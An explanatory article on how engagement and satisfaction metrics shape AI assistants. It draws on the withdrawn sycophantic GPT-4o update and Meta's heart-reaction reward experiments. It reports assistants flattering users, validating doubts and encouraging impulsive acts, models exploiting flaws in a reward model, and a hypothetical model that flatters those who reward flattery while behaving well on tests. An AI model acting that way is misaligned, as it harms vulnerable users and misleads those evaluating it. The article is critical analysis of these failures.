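# Engagement and satisfaction metrics for AI assistants, and the user groups their averages hide

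## What assistant makers measure and how it shapes the model

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Their makers revise the models often and judge each revision partly by numbers collected from users, such as how many press thumbs-up, which of two replies they choose, and how many come back the next week. These numbers are averages over everyone who took part, so they can rise even when a revision makes the assistant worse for some users.

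Suppose a company makes its assistant warmer and more agreeable. Of every hundred users, ninety-eight want help with recipes, emails and homework, and most of them prefer the new version and rate it higher. The other two are entering a manic episode. The old version questioned their plan to empty a savings account, but the new one encourages them. The approval rating (the share of rated replies that users marked thumbs-up) rises, and the company releases the update. Whether anyone at the company would notice the two users at risk depends on what it measures and how it uses the measurements.

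### From base model to release

In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice), OpenAI described how it trains its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the post, engineers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. They first use supervised fine-tuning to train it on a broad set of good replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model replies to a prompt and several reward signals score its replies. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

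OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and liked by users. These aims sometimes conflict, so the weight given to each matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. With real users, the rate of heart reactions was 9.7% higher at a weight of 0.1 than at zero, and 28% higher at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose.

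People cannot score every reply that a model writes in training, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgements. The usual recipe takes pairs of replies, with a record of which one a person preferred, and fits a score r to each reply so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With equal scores, A has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Those characters are meant for entertainment and company more than for practical help, and the team openly states that its goal is engagement, meaning how much people use the product.

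OpenAI then runs a candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release, though in May 2025 the blocking ones dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their metrics with those of users on the old one. These metrics are aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

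In such a test, as Nie and colleagues describe it, 10% of traffic typically goes to the new model and 10% to the current one, and the comparison runs for a week. They measure breadth as the share of periods in that week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over the whole group. They measure depth as a user's total engagement, averaged only over users who had some. A person who gives up on the product therefore lowers the breadth figure but is left out of the depth figure. Each result is a single number for the group, the percentage by which the new version's mean exceeds the old one's.

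### Who produces the signals

Paid raters mostly judge conversations on other people's behalf. Nie and colleagues showed trained annotators a character's description, the conversation so far and the latest replies. The annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. In a second set-up, they chatted with the character themselves. The team made rater preferences its main reward because the company controls what raters see and which guidelines they follow, whereas signals from real users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

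Thumbs, emoji reactions and picks between two replies come from users who choose to vote, and they can be a very small minority. Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, clustered in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. A 28% rise therefore meant an increase from roughly 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 13. Side-by-side choices can be far more numerous. A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), reports that ChatGPT displayed such comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the answers. People involved in the training told the newspaper that the internal name was LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

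Users who don't vote still leave a record of what they do. They may send another message within ten minutes, ask for the reply again, stay an hour, or come back another day. Companies also use this record to calculate retention, the share of users who return within a set period. In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about time spent and clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) also lists daily, weekly or monthly return among the things the company watches, on the grounds that people come back to what is useful. Logs record returns directly, but the company has to infer whether users did what they came for.

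Automated judges are language models that grade replies against a standard their developers wrote. Nie and colleagues used them to count false refusals, preachy replies and breaches of a character's instructions. They can grade far more conversations than paid raters can. A reward model is a borderline case because it is software, but it predicts the verdicts of the people who supplied its training data.

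### Reward and release test

A metric can shape a model in two ways. Companies can use it as a reward during training, which changes the model's weights so that it produces more of the kinds of replies that score higher. They can also use it as a release test to choose among finished versions without changing their weights. Companies often do both for one product. For *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI had AI models score replies during training, then quietly moved early builds onto live traffic for two weeks and ran blind comparisons, in which the new model beat its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

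Han and colleagues used their predictor of heart reactions both as a reward and as a forecast of how a candidate version of the assistant would fare. Across ten earlier versions, none of them trained directly on hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the observed change in heart reactions. The team therefore recommends it as a test that new versions must pass before release, provided that there are also separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

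Training shapes a model much more strongly than A/B testing does. Training in that experiment ran for around 10,000 steps with a batch of 128, which makes on the order of a million examples, each adjusting the model slightly. An A/B test leads to one decision, and it can only choose among behaviours that training has already produced. But it measures what real people did over days, whereas a reward model only predicts what they would have liked. When Nie and colleagues tested their twelfth version on prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful releases. In the A/B test, however, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to exploit places where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and the team afterwards treated any win rate above 65%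 as a warning.

An A/B test is a less reliable check when it measures the same signal used in training, because a model trained partly to please users will tend to pass a test of whether it pleases them. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, and the A/B test before its release also counted those ratings.

Retention is hard to use as a direct reward because it is measured days later and can't be attributed to a single reply. Han and colleagues note that such long-term signals are hard to model. An interest in retention can still shape the reward indirectly, through the choice of a signal that correlates with it. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly for this reason. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week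 were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations do not establish that a model which collects more hearts will keep more users.

### Selection by A/B test

Repeated A/B testing on retention is arguably a form of optimisation, even if no one ever trains a model on retention. A revision meant to fix one behaviour also shifts others, so a company that tests many revisions and keeps only those that raise retention selects for whatever changes in behaviour keep users, including accidental ones. Greater helpfulness keeps users, but so does agreeing with them, ending each answer with a further suggestion, rarely admitting ignorance (which might send them to a competitor), or encouraging an attachment to the assistant. Several of these are easier to achieve than real gains in helpfulness. The process resembles evolution, and also a crude kind of reinforcement learning in which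 each revision earns a reward of 1 or 0 and is kept only if it earns a 1.

Deciding whether to release or reject a proposed update puts little pressure on the model, because each decision passes on only one bit of information. This kind of selection probably hasn't done much to shape models so far. Eight releases would yield eight bits, compared with the million or so scored examples in one run of reinforcement learning.

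I'd be wrong to treat all bits alike, however.

Nie and colleagues ran A/B tests on promising training recipes as well as on finished models, and they changed their reinforcement-learning algorithm because the new one produced better engagement in those tests. A change like that also affects the versions trained afterwards. Public evidence only partly supports the argument's other premise, that retention is the deciding measure. The Meta team names engagement as its primary indicator of success, whereas OpenAI lists usage patterns as one of three aggregate measures and does not disclose how much each counts.

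### Segments, and three ways to lose one

A segment is a group of users or conversations that share a trait, pattern of use or situation. Language is one such trait, which Nie and colleagues monitor along with region when they assemble training data.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. That is perhaps 100,000 people, but a group that small relative to the total would barely affect an average across all users.

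A user's situation can change within a day, so the same person can belong to different segments at different times. Anthropic ran an automated classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures that the developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. If someone asks about a tax form at noon and a failing marriage at midnight, a table of results by country or age would not separate the two conversations.

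Small groups of users matter when an assistant has a very large user base. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality cannot capture every preference. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in a thousand users amounted to half a million people.

The two users in the manic episode could be harmed for any of three reasons, each needing a different remedy. First, ratings may be a poor measure of benefit, meaning what the assistant does for users by a standard they would endorse on reflection. The two users enjoy the encouragement and press thumbs-up like everyone else, so their ratings rise while their benefit falls. Splitting the ratings by segment would not reveal the harm, so the company needs a better measure.

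Even when a metric is sound, its average may hide a small group of dissatisfied users. If two users in a hundred rate a new version lower or stop using it, the other ninety-eight, who are content, outweigh them in the average. A breakdown by segment would expose the loss if the company had thought to look for that segment and had enough data on it.

The last possibility is that training has produced a model that infers who it is talking to, flatters the people who reward flattery, and gives everyone else sober advice. Such a model would behave well on test prompts written in the voice of an average user, so the company would have to test how it replies to people who write as those two do.

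## Helpfulness and the measures that stand in for it

To call ratings a poor measure of benefit, we need an idea of benefit that doesn't come from the ratings. People call a reply helpful in at least three senses. They may mean that the user liked it when it arrived, or that the user still approves of it after acting on it or thinking it over. They may also mean that it left the user better off, in health, money, friendships or understanding, whatever the user comes to think of it. Usually all three hold at once. For example, someone who asks for a cake recipe in grams instead of cups gets the right figures, is happy with them, and bakes a decent cake.

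### Four hard cases

A user lists his symptoms, and the assistant tells him bluntly and correctly that they point to type 2 diabetes. He presses thumbs-down. After a blood test and two months on a different diet, he is healthier and glad of the answer. He would now give the reply a thumbs-up, but it was recorded as a failure. The thumbs-down may still be informative, because a kinder answer could have been just as accurate, but one click doesn't show whether he objected to the diagnosis or to the way the assistant delivered it.

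A comforting falsehood is harder to judge. A widow asks whether her husband would have lived if she had called the ambulance sooner. He probably would have, but the assistant tells her that nothing could have saved him. She is grateful, and may remain so for the rest of her life if she never learns the truth. Whether the reply was good for her depends on whether a person's good includes having true beliefs about what matters most to her, and people disagree about that. Her later approval can't settle the question, because she approves only while she believes the falsehood.

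Sometimes an answer is helpful in all three senses, but the metrics fail to show it. A traveller asks which of two trains stops at her station, gets a one-line answer, and closes the app. She liked the answer, she would approve of it the next day, and it got her home. But she sent one message, stayed for twenty seconds, and had no reason to rate it. An assistant that needed four messages to reach the same answer would score better on most measures of engagement.

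The last case is a retired man who talks to the assistant for an hour every evening because he wants company. He knows that it is a program, and when his daughter asks, he says he would make the same choice again. He might be better off at a chess club, but a critic would need to know something about him and how he would otherwise spend the hour to judge that. His long sessions give him what he came for, but another user who meant to stop after ten minutes each night could leave the same log.

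A standard based on what the user would endorse on reflection falls between later approval and an outsider's view of what is good for the person. Under this standard, the widow's gratitude is not enough, because the test is whether she would still be grateful if she knew the facts. The retired man still decides how to spend his evenings, provided that he has thought about it.

### The case for trusting users

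Users know things that nobody else in the conversation does, such as what they have already tried, what they can afford and why they asked. They also live with the consequences. A company that overrules their ratings on the grounds that users don't know what is good for them needs another standard, and it may choose one that limits its legal risk or reflects its own tastes. Many complaints about preachy replies and needless refusals come from users who felt that someone had replaced their judgment with such a standard.

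They can also leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat tools in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used two or more. The team recruited mostly through technology forums, so the figure for the general public may well be lower. But people like these can easily switch away from a worse assistant, so a fall in use would reflect their judgment of it.

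This argument works best where users soon see the result, as with code that either runs or crashes. It is weaker where harm is slow or hidden, because people don't leave over a fault they haven't noticed. It is weakest where the harm affects the user's judgement, which the company would be trusting, as in a manic episode.

### Who votes, when, and what they can't see

Even if users are the best judges, a company hears from only some of them. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of conversations with a cooking and home-repair assistant that was open to every Alexa user in the United States. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users rated 16.7% of some 30,000 conversations, a high share for such systems, and the ratings clustered at 1 and 5. People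 with a middling experience mostly gave no rating, so a revision that made thousands of ordinary conversations slightly worse could barely change the average. The researchers also excluded conversations of fewer than three turns, so the data omit anyone who gave up straight away.

Voters differ in their habits as well as their experiences. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, respondents whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. The researchers attribute the gap to habit, though people who switch assistants may also be more demanding already. Either way, a change in the mix of voters can move an average even when the replies stay the same.

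Collecting ratings later also makes them better informed but harder to attach to a particular reply. A user who presses thumbs-up as soon as a reply appears has not yet run the code or seen the doctor. If the company asks a month later, the user knows much more, but neither the user nor the company can tell which of two hundred replies made the difference.

People miss some features of a reply however long they look at it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. They scored each reply on how much it soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Replies in both roles were more soothing than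 the default replies. The friend replies endorsed the writer's account more and offered fewer new perspectives, and the therapist replies did the opposite.

Crowd workers without clinical training rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. A majority of them spotted endorsement in only 60% of the replies where two clinically trained raters had both found it, but correctly found none in 86% of the replies without it.

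These crowd workers were judging replies to strangers. A person in distress who reads that she is right and her sister is wrong may be even less likely to notice the endorsement, or may notice it and be pleased. The experiment shows that raters can overlook a difference in substance when the tone is equally warm. Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone to see how the replies affected them, and sometimes the sister really is in the wrong. Still, it is plausible to infer that the overlooked endorsement does harm, based on research on friends who repeatedly discuss the same grievance.

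### Users against outside judges

If users miss things, a company might ask other people to judge the conversations. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read 100 of their rated conversations, twenty at each rating level, and score each from the user's point of view. The annotators agreed well with one another, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order and 0 is no relation. Their correlation with the users was only 0.24. When the team counted scores of 3 to 5 as positive and 1 to 2 as negative, the annotators and users agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

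Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter standards, since their average rating was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. Strictness can explain only part of the gap, and the two groups must also have been responding to different things. The 3.4 matches the average for all rated conversations, but users' ratings in a sample with twenty conversations at each level must average 3.0, so the difference on the same conversations was probably smaller. Strictness also wouldn't change how the conversations ranked against each other. If the annotators had passed 45 conversations, all of them among the 60 that users passed, the correlation would have been about 0.74.

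Annotators who judge a cooking assistant from a transcript can't tell whether the sauce set, how long the user had to wait, or whether a child was screaming in the background. A user, on the other hand, may give five stars to a good recipe that the assistant handled clumsily. High agreement between annotators shows that they apply a shared standard consistently, but doesn't prove that the standard is right.

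Outside judges of a conversation don't always agree with each other. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had annotators read 175 pairs of dialogues and guess which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, or choose "about the same". Two annotators judged each pair, and they gave the same answer in 47% of cases, or 65% with ties left out. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar each made 1,050 ratings of supportive conversations. Expertise helped up to a point, and the three mostly agreed, but they had reasonable disagreements often enough that the authors advise against treating expert ratings as the truth.

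In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, a much larger study, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine that displays an AI-written summary above its results and asks users how satisfied they are with it. On a held-out fifth of the searches, they compared users' ratings with automated scores of the summaries. Scores for faithfulness (whether the sources support the summary's claims) barely correlated with satisfaction, at 0.02 to 0.08. Scores for relevance to the question reached 0.22 to 0.32. The best language-model judge given only the question and the summary reached about 0.37. A model trained to interpret what the user did next, including clicks, reading times and new searches, reached 0.46.

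Wang and colleagues take satisfaction as the gold standard and conclude that judges who look only at the text miss much of what users care about. But a user who doesn't open the sources can't mark a summary down for misreporting them. The near-zero correlation for faithfulness could mean that the automated scores were poor, that users didn't care about errors, or that users couldn't see them. Only in the last case would the ratings fail to reflect a harm, and the correlations alone can't distinguish it from the other two. Someone would have to check the facts behind a sample of highly rated summaries.

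### What behaviour reveals

Since few people vote, companies also infer satisfaction from what users do, but satisfied and frustrated users often do the same thing. In ordinary web search, spending more than thirty seconds reading a page usually counts as a good sign. Wang and colleagues point out that when a summary has already tried to answer the question, the same thirty seconds may mean that the summary failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it made the user curious to read more.

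The best-known example of the problem comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both were among the main measures Bing's management used to judge progress, and by both the bug looked like an improvement. Users who didn't find what they wanted had searched again, and they had clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements had become more useful relative to the results.

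To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare the versions. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. The team wanted queries per session to fall, as long as people still completed their tasks. It therefore chose sessions per user as the main metric to increase, assuming that satisfied users come back more often.

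An assistant that leaves a step out of its instructions will get a follow-up question, just as Bing got a second query. Measuring sessions per user guards against counting that extra activity as success, and OpenAI watches return visits for much the same reason as Bing. The assumption that people come back because they were helped fits search well, since someone looking for a plumber has a task with an end and no reason to return to a search engine that fails at it. But people also return to an assistant because they feel attached to it or can't sleep, and then a return visit is weaker evidence that the last one did them good.

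### When people do more than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of this gap between behaviour and preference. They begin with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. The paper is about feeds of posts and videos, and the model assumes a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

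In the model a user has two selves. The considered self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self only reacts. With probability p an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one whatever the considered self wants. Once the considered self has had enough, every further item costs W and gives nothing back. Over a visit, this works out on average as

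session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items that followed because the user couldn't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self foresees this and the user stays away altogether.

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.75 and no hook (p = 0), the user looks at four items on average and gains 4. The platform can double the average session to eight items by making its content last better (q = 0.875), which also doubles the benefit to 8. Raising p to 0.8 instead produces the same session length but reduces the benefit to zero. If the platform raises p slightly further, the user abruptly quits after a long rise in session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user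 with no benefit.

The outcome is better when the same change makes content both more gripping and more valuable. Suppose that v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Benefit at first grows with session length, from 4 to a peak of 5 when p is 0.5 and sessions average five items. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions average about eleven and a half items. A test run while sessions were still short would correctly show engagement and benefit rising together, but a company that kept relying on that result would lengthen sessions past the point where benefit peaks.

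The model's standard is the user's own considered preference, so no outsider has to decide what is good for anyone. The retired man who wants an hour of company has a high q, and his long sessions count in full. For the man who meant to stop after ten minutes, p is high. In the model, people keep coming back as long as the benefit is above zero, so a company can learn little from return visits about which kind of user it has. Real users are probably worse than the considered self at foreseeing their own behaviour, and if so, some would return even at a loss. The paper also notes that the inner conflict differs from person to person (some people have no trouble with chips but can't leave nuts alone), so one change to a product can raise q for some users and p for others.

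### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians face a closely related problem. Survival takes years to measure, so a cancer trial may instead measure tumour size as a surrogate, their word for a proxy. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) examines the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is strongly and positively correlated with the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

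This can happen in three ways, all of which apply to assistants. First, the treatment may do harm through something other than the surrogate. A warmer assistant might draw people into more visits that are useful in themselves, while its warmth also encourages some of them in bad decisions. Second, a common cause may produce the correlation. People with interesting jobs may both visit more often and get more out of the assistant, in which case persuading other people to visit more does nothing for them. Third, the treatment may raise the surrogate mainly among people for whom a higher surrogate is bad.

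Suppose each extra visit adds 1 unit of benefit for 80% of users and takes away 2 units for the other 20%. The average effect of an extra visit is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4, so a company that studied this carefully would conclude that visits are good for users. It then makes a change that adds 0.1 visits per user in the large group and 1 visit per user in the small one.

| | Share of users | Extra visits per user | Benefit per extra visit | Contribution to average visits | Contribution to average benefit |
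|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 80% | 0.1 | +1 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Small group | 20% | 1 | −2 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| All users | 100% | 0.28 | +0.4 | +0.28 | −0.32 |

Visits rise by 0.28 per user, but average benefit falls by 0.32. The company would expect a gain of about 0.11 if it multiplied the rise in visits by the average effect of 0.4. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, and this calculation omits the covariance. It is negative when the change adds most visits where visits do most harm, and here it is −0.43. With the large group's increase at 0.1 visits per user, average benefit falls whenever the small group's increase is more than 0.2, so the small group only has to react a little over twice as strongly as the large one, not ten times.

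Breaking down visits by group wouldn't reveal the loss, because visits rise in both. The company would need evidence other than visit counts to learn how much each group benefits from a visit.

### Weak proxies and proxies that break

People often sum up such failures with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The most important distinction here is between a proxy that was weak all along and one that worked until someone began to optimise it.

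In the simplest version of a weak proxy, the score equals the true goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores selects partly for merit and partly for luck. If merit and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a version of the assistant that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better. That version is still an improvement, and a company that knows how noisy its scores are can discount them. However, much depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case in which errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, and enormous errors are more common than equally large differences in merit. Among the very highest scores, a higher score then tends to go with a worse result, because a score that high is almost certainly a mistake.

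A proxy can also break because optimisation changes the situation in which it worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers are better on average because people who know more write more. A reward model trained on those answers would learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it would produce longer answers that are no better. Optimisation may also go beyond the range in which anyone has checked the link between the proxy and the goal. This happens with the feed that becomes more gripping and more valuable together, where session length was a good guide to benefit up to five items and a bad one after that.

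The two faults need checks at different times. A company can detect a weak proxy before training by comparing ratings with better evidence of benefit for the same conversations. A proxy that breaks later will pass that check. In the surrogate example, a study of visits before the change would have correctly found that they helped on average. To find the fault, the company would have had to repeat the study on the visits that the change produced.

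## Assistants tuned on ratings and engagement

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. Users in the A/B test before release had liked it, but OpenAI has published no figures from the test. Two teams at Meta have described in detail how they tuned chatbots on emoji reactions and engagement, and their numbers help explain what can go wrong.

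### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests small changes to its training recipe separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI does not specify what the primary signal measures or how much influence it lost.

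Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on users' ratings. One change shifts a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to the ratings, or to a signal that behaves like them. The candid reply still leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4). A second change of the same size would also look safe if engineers tested it alone. With both changes, the candid reply trails by 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2), and training pushes the model towards flattery.

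OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, though researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, and a week later called that decision wrong.

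The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users began to notice the excessive praise over the weekend. OpenAI was also monitoring early usage and feedback, which led it to change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

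In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Days later it promised new rules under which concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch.

### The version called HH

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the decision, based on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers built many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees told the newspaper that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were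 more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant terms. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI still released HH.

This account differs from OpenAI's on two points. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but the newspaper's sources say a team had recognised the problem and was discussing it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI also doesn't mention return visits in its posts, referring only to "usage patterns" and to users having liked the model.

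The second difference affects how useful the promised remedy is. If the Times is right, a company that judged long-term satisfaction by return visits would have favoured HH more strongly, because people came back to it. A longer test might have produced a different result, since users who enjoy praise for a week may be tired of it after two months. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return as long as they gain anything at all, which gives little reason to expect a different result.

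The newspaper also reports that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had at the time blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH was live for only about four days, so it can't account for most of the harm since blamed on GPT-4o, including many of the nearly fifty mental health crises the Times found. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the problems as lasting through the spring and summer.

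Test users liked HH, but the public then complained about it. Perhaps most people did prefer it, and the average hid a minority who couldn't stand it and made most of the complaints. People who complain on social media are a self-selected group, like those who press thumbs-up. Or perhaps the same people enjoyed the praise at first and soon grew sick of it, so the test measured a liking that didn't last. OpenAI has the data to tell these explanations apart, but in its two posts it doesn't say how strong the preference was or how it varied among users.

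### User signals after the rollback

In the Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reproduces, a person who worked on GPT-4o describes the effect of relying on user feedback as a "wow" bump in daily active users. According to another passage, which the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The model may still have become better at everyday conversation, which those tests don't cover.

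GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from the few people who still used it daily. One of them, quoted in Fortune, wrote that any model can say it loves you, but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". A reward based on thumbs-up ratings would count this sincere approval in full, whether or not the attachment was good for the user.

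Later in 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as closing offers that begin "If you want…". TechRadar reported the update but gave no cause for the phrasing. Choosing models by how often users send follow-up messages or return would favour such endings, but a model could also learn the habit from examples in its training data, so the announcement is weak evidence about how OpenAI chooses its models.

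In October 2026 Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarised a new Journal report. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These results are compatible with continued training on user signals, provided that other rewards are strong enough to limit flattery.

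### Hearts as a reward

A company can measure how strong those other rewards need to be, as Han and colleagues did by comparing three versions of Meta AI that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions.

The team first built the predictor from a million examples of real conversations, labelling each reply by whether the user had given it a heart. Hearts are rare, so the team oversampled replies with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. The predictor used up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the chance of a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety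 reward to correct for this.

The assistant wrote four replies to each training prompt, and the algorithm adjusted it towards the highest-scoring one. Each version then went to randomly chosen users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
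| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% at the moderate weight and 16% at the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means paid annotators would be expected to prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap is 0.07 points, which means about 52%. These are modest losses on average. The safety figures come from prompts designed to provoke bad answers, so they overstate how often ordinary users would see a bad answer.

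Both tuned versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

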